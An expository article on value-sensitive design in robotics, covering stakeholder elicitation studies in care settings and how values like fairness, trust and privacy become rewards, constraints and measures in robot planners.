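# Value-sensitive design and mathematical models of fairness, trust and ethics for autonomous robots

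## Value-sensitive design and how robots make decisions

Value-sensitive design (VSD) is a method of designing technology that considers human values throughout the process. A value is something people consider important in life, such as fairness, privacy or safety. Robot planning is the part of robotics that determines which actions a robot should take to reach its goals. The two fields developed separately. VSD relies on interviews, careful definitions and prototypes, while planning needs numbers, limits and exact rules. A designer who wants a robot to treat people fairly, or to deserve their trust, has to connect the two by building a formal model of the value, which is a formula, constraint, logical rule or probability model that represents the value in the robot's decisions.

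### Origins of value-sensitive design

In *Value Sensitive Design* (2019), Friedman and Hendry trace the method to a 1992 paper by Batya Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn. The paper analysed human and machine agency, drew conclusions for responsible system design, and ended with a call for empirical study of people's moral psychology. The method still combines philosophical analysis with fieldwork. Friedman first used the term "value sensitive design" in print in 1996. In 1999 she and Kahn joined the computer scientist Alan Borning at the University of Washington, where they set up a laboratory for the approach.

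Before value-sensitive design (VSD), philosophers and social scientists had studied how computers change people's lives, but their work gave engineers little guidance on what to build. Scandinavian designers offered such guidance through participatory design, which involves workers in designing the systems they will use, but at that time they focused only on the workplace. VSD was meant for any technology in any setting. Its founders rejected names such as "value-centered design" because these seemed to imply that values would dominate every other technical consideration. Most early projects concerned information systems, but researchers have since done similar studies in robotics. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), for example, considers the perspectives of several stakeholder groups.

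### Three investigations, two kinds of stakeholder

A robot carrying medicines from a hospital pharmacy to a ward might have a choice between a short corridor past the emergency department and a long one through a service area. The free space in hospital corridors changes by the hour. In *Towards Considerate Embodied AI* (2026), a co-design study of healthcare robots, one participant described aisles that narrow as gurneys line the halls, and another had seen nurses walking sideways.

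VSD approaches the robot through three kinds of investigation. In a conceptual investigation, designers ask whom the robot will affect, which values are at stake and what each value means. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, published by Friedman, Kahn and Borning in 2006, compares two meanings of trust. In the paper's own account, people trust when they are vulnerable to harm from others yet believe that those others would not harm them. An American advisory board on computer science had used the word for systems that perform as expected. A nurse may rely on the robot to be punctual and still suspect the hospital of watching her through the robot's cameras, so engineers will measure different things depending on which definition they adopt.

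In an empirical investigation, designers study the people concerned through interviews, surveys, observation or experiments, including gaps between what people say and what they do. In a technical investigation, they study which values an existing design supports or hinders, or how a new design could support them better. Designers can do the investigations in any order, and they often return to one after seeing the results of another. In an early project on web cookies, the researchers first worked out what informed consent requires. They checked five years of browser versions against those criteria, found that browsers in 1999 still accepted all cookies by default, and redesigned the Mozilla browser. After trials of the redesign, they added the criterion that requests for consent must not distract people so much that they answer by rote.

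Direct stakeholders are people who use a technology; indirect stakeholders do not use it, but it affects them. The standard example is a medical records system, which doctors and insurers use and which may expose patients' private information. For the delivery robot, pharmacists and ward nurses are direct stakeholders, and a patient on a bed in the short corridor is an indirect one. One person can hold both roles, as when a nurse unloads the robot and later pushes a bed past it. Indirect stakeholders can also disagree with each other. When researchers surveyed 750 people crossing a plaza shown live on office screens, more women than men expressed concern about their privacy.

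A value tension arises when serving one value, or one group's values, makes it harder to serve another. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, compare values to the threads of a spider's web, where touching one moves the rest. In the hospital, delivering medicine promptly conflicts with keeping the passage clear for beds. VSD gives designers ways to find and discuss such tensions, but Friedman and Hendry concede that it has no principled framework for weighing one stakeholder's interests against another's. The robot's planner needs a way to weigh them, because the robot has to enter one corridor or the other.

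### The two corridors as a planning problem

Planning software commonly treats the choice as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step decisions. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the robot standing at the junction with its load. An action is something the robot can do in that state. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action leads from one state to another. A reward is a number the robot receives for an outcome, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 sets the weight of later rewards. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and the software looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

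Suppose the short corridor takes two minutes, except that on one trip in ten the robot blocks a bed and needs four. The long corridor always takes five minutes and has no beds. If the robot loses one point for each minute, the short corridor has an expected score of −(0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4) = −2.2 and the long one −5. The robot will take the short corridor on every trip, because the calculation includes only its travel time and not the effect on patients.

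One remedy is a soft cost, a penalty that the robot may accept in exchange for a large enough gain. If the penalty is 20 points per blocked bed, the short corridor's score falls to −2.2 − 0.1 × 20 = −4.2, which is still better than −5. The robot changes its route only if the penalty is above 28 points. Whoever sets the penalty at 28 has decided, perhaps without noticing, that one blocked bed is as bad as 28 minutes of late medicine.

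The other remedy is a hard constraint, a limit that a plan may never break. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets out the usual form, which adds a separate cost function and a budget to an MDP. With a budget of zero, the robot must avoid every state that carries a cost, so it always takes the long corridor. A budget above zero tolerates some cost. If the hospital allows an average of one blocked bed in twenty trips, the best plan with these two actions uses each corridor half the time and averages 3.6 minutes a trip. *Human-Centric Active Perception for Autonomous Observation* (2020) frames a single robot problem with weights and again with thresholds. Ward staff would probably find "one bed in twenty trips" easier to discuss than a weight of 28.

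Penalties also give less assurance when a machine learns its policy by trial and error. If the penalty is badly tuned, the machine may keep breaking the limit, as *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints* (2025) notes in work on bridge maintenance. Hard constraints also have a weakness, because they depend on the robot's picture of its surroundings. In *Policy Library CBF*, Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) built a filter that checks a robot's commands as it moves, and tested it in simulated narrow corridors, among other settings. The filter simulates several fallback manoeuvres a short time ahead, keeps those that stay within the limits, and changes the intended command as little as possible. Its safety result assumes that the area the robot perceives as safe really is safe.

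A hospital robot cannot see round the corner. For such cases there is the partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the robot cannot see the full state and acts on a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, give the rule for revising the belief b after action a and observation o:

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o | b, a)

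Here s is the old state, s′ is the new one, and the divisor makes the probabilities add up to one. A puzzle illustrates the formula: an agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger (−100 points) and the other a treasure (+10). If the agent listens before choosing a door, it loses 1 point and has an 85% chance of hearing correctly.

The delivery robot can also pause at the junction for half a minute to listen for an approaching bed, and it correctly detects whether one is coming 85% of the time. If it hears a bed, the probability that one is coming rises from 10% to about 39%; if it hears nothing, the probability drops to about 2%. With the penalty at 20, the best plan is to listen, then take the long corridor if it hears a bed and the short one otherwise.

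| Plan | Average minutes per trip | Beds blocked per 100 trips | Expected reward (penalty 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always short | 2.2 | 10 | −4.2 |
| Always long | 5.0 | 0 | −5.0 |
| Toss a coin | 3.6 | 5 | −4.6 |
| Listen, then choose | 3.2 | 1.5 | −3.5 |

Tossing a coin is slower than listening and blocks more beds, so nobody has a reason to choose it. The other three of these four plans form the Pareto front, the set of plans in which no aim can be improved without making another worse. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two ways to choose a plan. Designers can show people the whole set and let them pick, or assume a formula for people's preferences beforehand and search only for plans that suit it.

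Listening also illustrates Friedman and colleagues' advice to treat most value conflicts as constraints on the design space rather than as either/or choices. Adding a microphone and listening for half a minute eliminates most of the blocked beds, which leaves the hospital with far less to disagree about.

### Forms that a model of a value can take

A value can enter a robot's plan as a quantity to maximise, a limit, a logical rule or an estimate of something in a person's mind. Minutes saved are a quantity, and the number of beds the robot may block is a limit. A rule might require the robot to move to the wall when a bed approaches, unless its load is for an emergency. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) treats values as goals and turns them into social, legal, ethical, empathetic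 and cultural requirements. Software can then check these requirements for conflicts while the system is still being designed.

Models usually express fairness as a quantity or a limit calculated across people or places, such as the longest wait of any ward or the gap between two groups' waits. The choice between these measures depends on a principle of distributive justice, a view of how benefits and burdens should be shared. A robot can still favour some people over others when its model leaves fairness out. *From Learning to Relearning* (2021) describes a hypothetical medicine robot that learns from past records that women tolerate longer waits in emergency rooms. Such a robot could then make women wait longer. If its designers included a limit on the difference in waiting time between women and men, that policy would be ruled out.

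Models of robot decision-making mostly represent trust as an estimate. A robot cannot observe how far a nurse trusts it, so a modeller can make her trust a hidden part of the state in a POMDP and let the robot infer it from what she does, such as how often she steps in. Kurniawati (2021), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics*, counts people's characteristics and intentions among the things a robot can observe only in part. Trust calibration, the match between how far a person trusts the robot and how reliable it is, is a more sensible aim than maximum trust, because a nurse who trusts an unreliable robot stops checking it.

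Designers tend to encode moral principles as hard constraints or logical rules, because most people would not accept deceiving a patient in exchange for a quicker delivery. But choosing this form is itself a moral position, because a utilitarian, who judges actions by the total welfare they produce, would put ethics into the reward.

### What would make such a model usable

People can use any of these models well only if the robot can compute with it, it is faithful to what people meant, and people can inspect and contest it.

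Computation used to be the main obstacle to using POMDPs. Solving one exactly is PSPACE-hard, so in practice no efficient general method is known. Kurniawati recalls that most test problems once had fewer than 30 states and that the best programs took many hours to solve them. The first approximate solver to do well on problems with hundreds of states handled one with 870 in about 50 hours, and later solvers have made POMDPs practical for many realistic robot tasks. Including values still adds computation. Tracking one nurse's trust at five levels multiplies the number of states by five, and tracking two nurses' trust multiplies it by 25.

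A model can be unfaithful before anyone writes a formula, because it may be unable to represent what people care about. Friedman and colleagues ran into this problem with UrbanSim, a program that forecasts how cities grow. Some residents cared most about walkable neighbourhoods, but a simulation coarse enough for car traffic cannot represent walking, so including that value required a finer spatial scale. Faithfulness also depends on where the model is used. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) warns that results from hospital trials depend on layout, tasks and handoff procedures, and do not transfer directly to a hospital that works differently. Even two units of one hospital can differ. Boinot, in *A robot as a co-worker?*, summarises a 2008 study by Mutlu and Forlizzi in which staff in a post-natal unit, which had few emergencies and always had someone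 there to load the linen, got on better with their delivery robot than other staff did. The one-in-ten chance of meeting a bed would be wrong for that unit, and the penalty might be too.

The biggest weakness of a single reward is that the decisions it produces are hard to inspect. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, imagine asking why a robot broke a vase and learning only that swerving would have lowered its score by 3.451. With separate aims, the answer could be that swerving would have raised the risk of hitting the family dog by half a percentage point. The owner could then argue that the estimate is wrong or that the risk was worth taking. Hayes and colleagues also object that a single reward leaves engineers guessing at other people's preferences. In the hospital, a nurse who thinks a blocked bed is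 worse than 28 minutes of late medicine needs to be able to find that number and reach someone who can change it.

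## Finding out what stakeholders value

Before designers can put a value into a robot's plan, they need to know whom the robot affects and what those people mean by the words they use for values. VSD researchers call this work elicitation. It starts with a list of stakeholders, continues with interviews, scenarios or workshops, and produces a set of defined values and a map of the conflicts between them. *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI* (Umbrello, Capasso and colleagues, 2021) lists 14 methods that Friedman and Hendry have proposed for VSD. Recent studies of social robots use several of them.

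### Interviews in a nursing home

*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (September 2025) concerns a robot for a Swiss nursing home. It would bring residents to therapy on time, which would also save staff some work. The robot would receive an assignment, find the resident, give a reminder, guide the resident to the therapy room, keep up contact on the way and hand the resident over to the therapist.

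The direct stakeholders were residents, caregivers and therapists. The indirect ones were relatives, who might worry about safety, and other staff, whose workplace the robot would change. The researchers used this analysis to recruit five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. Including the relatives revealed an objection based on their own privacy. Residents seemed willing to let the robot know about their hobbies and former jobs so that it could make conversation, but all three relatives disliked the idea of giving it information about the family. Some caregivers also thought family matters were unsuitable for discussion in a hallway, though they weren't defending their own privacy.

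Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes. The interviewer first asked what mattered in each of the robot's six tasks, both as staff do it now and as a robot might do it. The participant then received 14 cards, each defining a value, chose the three most important for each task, and explained the choice. Asking the open questions first let people answer in their own words before they saw the researchers' vocabulary. The researchers also held two 90-minute focus groups. Staff talked about benefits and problems, while residents watched a real robot act out parts of the job and said what they liked.

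One researcher labelled words and passages in the transcripts with 315 codes and merged them into 104. A colleague independently assigned values to the original codes, and the team settled differences by discussion. This produced 22 values. Fourteen were from the cards, all of which participants had chosen at least once, and eight were new. Six of the new values came from the researchers' reading of the answers: care, collaboration, efficiency, enjoyment, individuality and perceived control. A bystander added humour and a caregiver added mindfulness.

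Competence came up most often, followed by individuality, trust and safety. Autonomy came up much less often. Using these counts as weights in a reward would be a mistake, because a planner could then easily make the wrong choice when a resident refuses therapy. The researchers point out that autonomy came up mostly in discussions of such a refusal, whereas safety matters during the whole trip. When asked about a refusal, every group agreed that the resident should have the final say.

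The definitions on the cards also affected the answers. The researchers had merged the right to equality and freedom from bias into one card called fairness, and defined it as decent behaviour and an honest attitude towards others, so residents talked about being treated decently and addressed formally. The study contains little about how to divide a robot's time fairly, though one resident said it would be fair to the others if the robot helped someone else instead of waiting for a therapy session to end.

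Participants understood trust more broadly than the card's definition, a firm belief that a person or thing is reliable. They wanted the robot to find the right resident and the right room, but one resident also expected it to keep conversations confidential, and another wanted to be able to trust its decisions. These last two answers are closer to the trust between people that Friedman, Kahn and Borning describe, and a reliability score would leave them out.

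### Mapping the disagreements

Once the values have definitions, researchers can go back through the tasks and look for value tensions. The nursing-home study found four main ones.

| Situation | Residents | Other groups | Researchers' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A resident refuses therapy | Did not ask for persuasion | Wanted the robot to motivate the resident before accepting a refusal | Explain the benefits, accept the decision and notify staff |
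| A resident wants to return alone | Some preferred this | Caregivers feared accidents and residents getting lost | Negotiate, accept the decision and notify staff |
| The robot makes small talk | Willing to share hobbies and former jobs | Relatives opposed the use of family information | Discuss current events unless the resident brings up something personal |
| A resident feels unwell | Expected conversations to stay confidential | Caregivers wanted to know | Ask the resident's permission before telling staff |

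The groups also disagreed among themselves. Some residents thought it was enough for the robot to knock and come in, while another wanted it to ask permission. Two relatives thought the robot should show some authority, as long as it was polite, but residents associated respect with being allowed to make their own decisions.

The researchers came up with the proposals in the last column, and it is still unclear whether these would satisfy the participants. The proposal for returning alone leaves much of the conflict unresolved, because the robot accepts the resident's decision but then alerts a caregiver, who may overrule the resident. This may well be the best a robot can do, since a caregiver can judge the resident's condition better. But the researchers warn that residents could come to feel that staff are watching them through the robot.

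Sometimes a disagreement leads to a better design. The same paper describes an earlier study of a robot that watches for falls in the bathroom. Medical staff worried about the older person's dignity and wanted filming to stop on request, but caregivers saw observation as part of their duty. The developers then worked on software that analyses the position of a person's joints without storing the camera footage. This reduces the conflict, much as the microphone did for the delivery robot.

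### Scenarios and workshops

Interviews work less well for a technology that nobody has used. Designers therefore write value scenarios, which are short stories that show a future technology in use and its wider effects on people. A group can discuss a story in a workshop and record its ideas on a mind map.

Poprcova, Lefter and colleagues (2025), in *Value Elicitation for a Socially Assistive Robot Addressing Social Anxiety*, ran such a workshop at Delft University of Technology. Eight participants, mostly academics who develop and study technology for mental healthcare, split into two groups of four. They read about Tim, a doctoral student who avoids small talk and struggles with presentations. Tim practises social situations with a robot that tracks his voice, posture and facial tension, and reads data from a wristband. During the session, which took about 70 minutes, participants wrote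 down risks, benefits and design ideas, marked the ones they found most important or inspiring, discussed the results and presented a concept.

One group asked how the robot could reproduce the situations that trigger anxiety, and proposed several personalities, faces and voices, as well as simulated groups of people. The other group doubted that a robot would solve the problem. This group wanted the robot to teach specific skills instead of monitoring the user, and called for a long-term study with students.

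Afterwards the researchers translated the notes into values. "Shame" became emotional comfort, and the question "Is robot feedback even good?" became two values, meaningful feedback and acceptance. A different analyst might have read that question as a doubt about whether to build the robot. The paper's final list of values from highly rated ideas leaves out technological independence and behavioural adaptation, although both came from highly rated worries that people would rely on the robot too much or become less able to act naturally.

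The story may have influenced the results too. In it, Tim worries that others will notice him behaving as he practised with the robot, and one group then listed a similar risk. Tim also says he feels safe because the robot does not judge him, and safety appeared among the benefits. Designers could test for this influence by giving another group a story in which the robot fails. More importantly, nobody took part as a person with social anxiety. Poprcova and colleagues plan to include such people in later work. Until then, their list is best read as questions to ask people with social anxiety.

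### A list of values drawn up by experts

Designers can also start from what other researchers have found. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, searched four databases for work on social robots in healthcare, education and private homes. They took 235 passages from the 43 papers they kept and grouped them into 24 topics under nine values.

The researchers then brought in specialists in the ethics and philosophy of technology. The paper reports six experts, although its two focus groups add up to five. The experts first read four fictional scenarios, which the researchers had generated with ChatGPT and edited to remove references to moral values. Each expert wrote down the values they saw before the group discussed them. They saw the list from the literature only after this discussion, and in the last hour they discussed how the values depend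 on who uses a robot, where, when and why.

The final list has 26 topics under eight values: agency, connectedness, privacy, autonomy, equity, dignity, virtue and welfare. Each topic is either a benefit or a concern. Under connectedness, for example, a robot can provide companionship but can also replace human company. The experts separated agency, which here means physical freedom, from autonomy, which means thinking and deciding without outside influence. A robot that lifts someone out of bed increases their agency, but it reduces their autonomy if it also nudges them to buy its manufacturer's products.

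They also replaced equality with equity, meaning that a robot should treat people differently where their circumstances differ, so that the outcomes are equal. HRI Value Compass' *Equity*, the list's online page on fairness, cites a study in which children instead expected a robot to "treat everyone equally" and not to have a favourite child. A classroom robot that spends more time with a struggling pupil would meet the experts' definition but might look unfair to the class. Designers would have to explain the difference to the children or reconsider the rule.

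Abbo and colleagues turned the list into a web tool for human-robot interaction (HRI), the HRI Value Compass. Designers describe their robot's setting and then work through the topics with the help of questions and references. In a pilot, 20 people with experience in the field, most of them students, each used the tool on two scenarios. On a five-point scale, they gave an average of 4.05 to the statement that it helped them find values they would otherwise have missed, but only 2.90 to the statement that they would use it in their own studies. Sessions took 70 minutes on average, and participants complained about long and repetitive questions. The pilot did not test whether the values participants found were the ones that patients, pupils or residents would name. The reviewed papers came from authors in North America and Western Europe, so the list may fit other places less well.

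### Telling what people want from what is right

Suppose that everyone on a ward, including the patients, would like the delivery robot to serve polite patients first. Interviewing them and coding the answers would record this preference and turn it into a value, perhaps courtesy, but neither step, however carefully done, would show that the rule is wrong.

Umbrello and colleagues attribute a general form of this objection to Albrechtslund (2007) and Manders-Huits (2011), who argued that VSD has no clear way of separating moral values from stakeholders' mere preferences. An ethical theory could provide one, but VSD does not commit its users to any. For the same reason, it has no principled way to rank residents' autonomy against caregivers' concern for safety, and a group that nobody interviewed has no say.

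Starting from a list of values, such as the one Friedman and colleagues drew up for information systems, reduces this dependence on who takes part. But a list can also limit in advance which values are considered. Umbrello and colleagues cite Borning, one of VSD's founders, and Muller (2012) among those who prefer to elicit values from stakeholders, and add that fixed lists are often too vague to assess a particular system. The nursing-home study supports the concern about lists. Individuality, the second most frequently mentioned value, was not on any of the cards. Participants raised it in response to the open questions, which suggests that a list does less harm when people can add to it.

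One reply to the critics is that VSD does have moral commitments. Friedman and her colleagues have more recently grounded moral values in human well-being, justice and dignity, which they regard as universal even though people express them differently. This would be enough to reject the rule about polite patients, since it is unjust to make someone wait longer for medicine because of their manners. It gives much less guidance about the resident who wants to walk back alone, because well-being counts in favour of an escort, dignity counts against one, and the three values are not ranked.

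### Care-centred design

The ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe gave a more specific reply with care-centred VSD, which takes its moral content from care ethics, a tradition in moral philosophy that emphasises relationships and how people respond to each other's needs. Following the political theorist Joan Tronto, van Wynsberghe names four values that a care robot should support. Attentiveness is the ability to recognise another person's needs. Responsibility means taking on the task of meeting those needs, and competence means being able to do it well. Responsiveness, or reciprocity, is the ability of the person receiving care to guide the caregiver.

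Designers apply the approach in six steps. They describe a care practice as it exists without the robot, and analyse its values, roles and responsibilities. They then describe the robot and analyse the practice again with the robot in it. They compare the two situations and recommend changes to the design or to policy. These steps focus designers on the care relationship rather than the machine. For instance, a robot may reliably remind residents about therapy but replace the daily visit in which a caregiver notices that someone is unwell.

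Care ethics gives designers a reason to overrule some preferences, because attentiveness concerns people's needs, and a rude patient needs medicine as much as a polite one. But it also brings back the problem of fixed lists. Umbrello and colleagues argue that van Wynsberghe's four values obscure others, such as privacy and efficiency, and that they focus on caregiver and patient even though technology companies are also becoming part of healthcare. Later work by Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe made room for more values, including individual autonomy.

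The extension by Umbrello and colleagues takes values from three sources. The United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals supply values to promote, such as health at all ages. A European Commission expert group supplies values to respect: human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, which means that people can understand a system and hold someone accountable for it. The remaining values come from stakeholders and the particular setting. An acceptable design must meet the expert group's values, which therefore act like hard constraints in a planner, and should pursue the development goals as far as possible.

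Umbrello and colleagues apply this extension to PHAROS 2.0, a robot that recommends and monitors physical exercise for older people at home. It stores information about users' health, their exercises and their caregivers. An analysis based on the four care values could easily overlook these databases, but prevention of harm makes them a central concern. This is an improvement, though the added values have a different source of authority. They come from international agreement and an expert committee, and a critic could still ask why a resident should accept them. The extension also leaves open what to do when two of the minimum conditions conflict, as safety and autonomy do on the walk back from therapy.

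### Making the method usable for engineers

In *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, a master's thesis at Delft, Landuyt (2026) tried to use care-centred VSD inside a Dutch robotics company. The project concerned how a wheeled robot should move through corridors in hospitals and care homes. Landuyt drew on interviews with 19 people, including caregivers and engineers, and found that the two professions used the same words for different things.

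| Value | Care staff | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Reading a patient's body language | Detecting people and obstacles with sensors |
| Responsibility | Relieving staff of work | Legal liability when something goes wrong |
| Competence | Patients trust the robot enough to follow it | The robot completes its task |
| Reciprocity | An exchange between people, such as a chat over coffee | A pleasant extra |
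| Justice | Not excluding older people | A general solution for everyone |

These definitions come from one project, as Landuyt says, and should not be taken as typical of all nurses or engineers. They still show how a team can agree on a list of values and then build something that half its members did not intend. For example, an engineer could call the robot attentive because its sensors detect everyone in the corridor, while a nurse would expect an attentive robot to notice that a patient looks dizzy.

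The engineers were willing to consider patients' needs but said they had no structure for doing so while writing software. Landuyt blames this partly on the six steps, which go from describing the robot to evaluating it and skip its development. Engineers make moral decisions before the evaluation. For example, Landuyt found that navigation software the project had taken over gave a fixed weight of 11 to passing people in a consistent way and a weight of 2 to progress towards the destination. Changing these weights required editing the code.

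Landuyt therefore rearranged the method into a repeating cycle of exploration, development and integration, and used a values hierarchy to translate each value into a technical requirement. The engineers had mostly kept quiet when they saw ethical requirements as text, but began to debate them when they saw the cycle as a diagram. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because Landuyt worked in the team, collected much of the material informally and had no second team for comparison. Landuyt acknowledges that others may find the result hard to reproduce.

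### Asking about robots that people have never met

Most stakeholders have to imagine the robot they are asked about, and what they imagine may be quite different from the robot that arrives. But the residents in the Swiss nursing home saw a real robot during their focus group, and they made practical requests about how it should move. They wanted a robot overtaking them in the hallway to pass on their left, adjust its speed and give a signal, details few people would think of when asked whether they value safety.

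Landuyt showed 20 people videos of two robot navigation programs in a busy hallway, a narrow passage and an emergency. The standard program tends to keep to its path and stop for people, while the other moves aside earlier. In the two everyday situations, hospital participants strongly preferred the standard program because it was predictable, and some called the other one erratic. Care home participants preferred the program that moved aside and saw it as attentive to residents. If this holds up, designers cannot assume that corridor behaviour that works well in a hospital will also suit a care home.

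The comparison was not quite fair, however, because the standard program could plan around walls and dead ends, while the experimental one focused on people and had trouble navigating the building. This weakness may explain some of the hospital participants' dislike. The simulated pedestrians also walked along fixed paths and never reacted to the robot. The thesis's breakdown of the 20 participants lists care workers, support staff, managers, engineers, a doctor and two people described as user or support representatives, but no residents.

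In the emergency, participants from both kinds of institution preferred the experimental program, which Landuyt describes as the more aggressive choice because it kept people and equipment moving. People had often talked about justice and patients' autonomy in earlier interviews, so Landuyt concludes that interviews can record an idealised picture of care that people abandon when they face a concrete case. That conclusion seems too strong, because someone can care about residents' independence and still want the corridor cleared in an emergency, and the interviewers may not have asked about emergencies. Either way, a designer who had relied on the interviews alone would have put autonomy first in an emergency, when participants did not want that.

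Better prototypes help only up to a point, because people change as they get used to a robot. A resident who welcomes small talk in the first week may be tired of it by the third month, and a caregiver may stop checking on residents once the robot has proved reliable. Umbrello and colleagues expect some values to emerge only after a robot is in use, and would then have designers repeat the whole process. For the therapy robot, that would mean returning to the same residents after some months of daily walks and asking which of their earlier answers they would change.

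## Turning values into requirements and measurable quantities

Interviews and workshops give designers a list of defined values, but a robot's planner cannot use a word like "privacy" directly. Someone has to decide what the robot must do to respect people's privacy, and then choose something it can count or limit. Researchers call this operationalising a value, and it is one of the harder parts of VSD. *A robot with human values* (2025), which applied VSD to a robot for the agri-food sector, identifies operationalisation as one of five factors that limited how much the method could contribute.

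### The values hierarchy

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed the values hierarchy in 2013 to make this step more systematic. Its top level is a value. The middle level consists of norms, which express what it means to respect or pursue the value in a particular setting, and the bottom level consists of design requirements specific enough for engineers to work with. In *Design for values*, van de Poel (2024) distinguishes conceptualisation from specification in moving down the levels. Conceptualisation clarifies what a value means, largely without regard to the setting, and specification then turns that meaning into norms and requirements for one setting.

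*From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), the Delft Design for Values Institute's report on a lecture, uses hen housing as an example. The value is animal welfare. One norm that serves it is enough living space, which becomes a requirement of at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of the area.

None of these steps is a deduction, so a person could accept that hens need enough space and still insist on 600 square centimetres without contradiction. Someone who thinks welfare depends on how an animal feels might measure stress instead of floor area. Someone in the lecture's audience asked whether a designer who cares about welfare should refuse to design a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question matters morally, but said his approach does not cover it.

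Each requirement exists for the sake of the norm above it, and each norm for the sake of the value above it. Following van de Poel, *Designing for human rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) lists four forms of this relation. The lower item can be a means to the higher one, a goal that contributes to it, something that makes it possible without contributing directly, or the removal of an obstacle to it. For example, a menu for withdrawing permission to film makes control possible, although it protects nobody's privacy until someone uses it. Designers can also start with an existing requirement and ask what it is for. An engineer could ask this about the weight of 11 for passing people consistently, which Landuyt found in a care robot's navigation software.

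People can disagree at any level of the hierarchy, so van de Poel also suggests using it to find out where they disagree. Two relatives may define privacy the same way but want different rules, or want the same rule for different reasons. In the second case they have what the political philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, and the designers can go ahead without resolving the disagreement over reasons.

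### Two measures of privacy for a home robot

Van de Poel describes three conceptions of privacy for personal information. In the first, people have privacy when others do not know the information. In the second, they have it when they control who receives the information and for what purpose. The third, contextual integrity, requires information to flow according to the norms of the setting, so a patient's doctor may see her medical data but her employer may not. Van de Poel shows that each conception would lead to a different e-health app. A robot's planner also needs a quantity it can calculate, one level below the requirements, and the conceptions lead to different quantities too.

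Suppose a woman asks her home robot to find her glasses. They are equally likely to be in the bedroom, where her husband is resting, and in the living room, where a neighbour is visiting. Searching the bedroom would put the husband on camera for 40 seconds, and he has agreed to this. Searching the living room would put the neighbour on camera for 10 seconds, and nobody has asked for her consent.

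| | Privacy as secrecy | Privacy as control |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | The robot should learn as little about people as its task allows | People should decide what the robot records about them |
| Requirement | Keep footage of identifiable people to a minimum | Film people only with their current permission |
| Quantity | Seconds of footage of anyone | Seconds of footage of people who have not given permission |
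| Bedroom | 40 | 0 |
| Living room | 10 | 10 |
| Where the robot looks first | Living room | Bedroom |

If person i is in view for tᵢ seconds, the total time in view, summed over people, is Σᵢ tᵢ. The total for people who have not given permission is Σᵢ (1 − kᵢ)tᵢ, where kᵢ is 1 if person i has given permission and 0 otherwise. A planner could penalize either quantity or cap it at a fixed limit.

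The two measures also lead to different behaviour. Under the second, the robot can lower its penalty by asking the neighbour for permission. Under the first, it would never ask, because asking takes time and gains nothing. But it would point its camera at the floor whenever it could, which it has no reason to do under the second measure once everyone has agreed.

A designer could combine the two measures by forbidding footage without permission and adding a soft penalty for footage taken with permission. The robot would then ask the neighbour, search the living room if she agrees and go to the bedroom if she refuses. This seems better than either measure alone, but it still depends on a judgement that permission matters more than the amount of footage. The variable kᵢ also simplifies consent. Informed consent means that people choose freely after learning how others will use the data, but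 a neighbour who says yes to a robot in her friend's living room may neither choose freely nor know how the footage will be used. Neither formula covers contextual integrity, because neither has a term for who sees the footage afterwards. To cover it, the planner would have to count data transfers that break the household's rules.

### Starting from human rights

Choosing a measure depends heavily on judgement, but a more orderly process might make the judgements visible and easier to repeat. Aizenberg and van den Hoven propose fixing the values at the top of the hierarchy and letting stakeholders work out the rest. They take dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity from the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, which they regard as the most widely shared set of values among EU member states. They accept that other cultures may choose differently. They treat the Charter's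 rights as moral values rather than as law, so stakeholders can arrive at requirements that go beyond legal obligations.

In one example, stakeholders interpret privacy as informed consent, confidentiality and the right to have data erased. Informed consent becomes a rule that people must actively opt in, and confidentiality becomes a form of encryption that lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Other stakeholders might find these norms insufficient or irrelevant in another setting.

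Some requirements concern who should do a task. Aizenberg and van den Hoven discuss a robot that lifts patients out of bed, a case previously studied by Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe. Engineers can specify part of this task, such as raising the patient safely at a certain angle and speed. But lifting also helps caregiver and patient build a relationship, and patients who trust their caregiver are more honest about symptoms. A planner could meet every requirement for angle and speed yet eliminate the interaction that encourages this honesty. The right response may be to leave some or all of the lifting to a person.

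The proposal is a roadmap with a fixed starting point, which prevents a group from voting to remove equality from the list of values. But a team that started with dignity could produce either of the two measures of footage, so most of the disagreement would remain.

### A workshop for car engineers

Carmakers ran into the same difficulty in 2016, when the US road safety regulator asked developers of automated vehicles to explain how they had dealt with "ethical considerations". Some manufacturers and engineering organisations supported the idea but objected that no engineering method existed for it. The regulator removed the item a year later. *A Framework for Addressing Ethical Considerations in the Engineering of Automated Vehicles* (Millar, Paz and colleagues, 2020) presents such a method, built from VSD. The team refined it in seven trial workshops and then studied an eighth.

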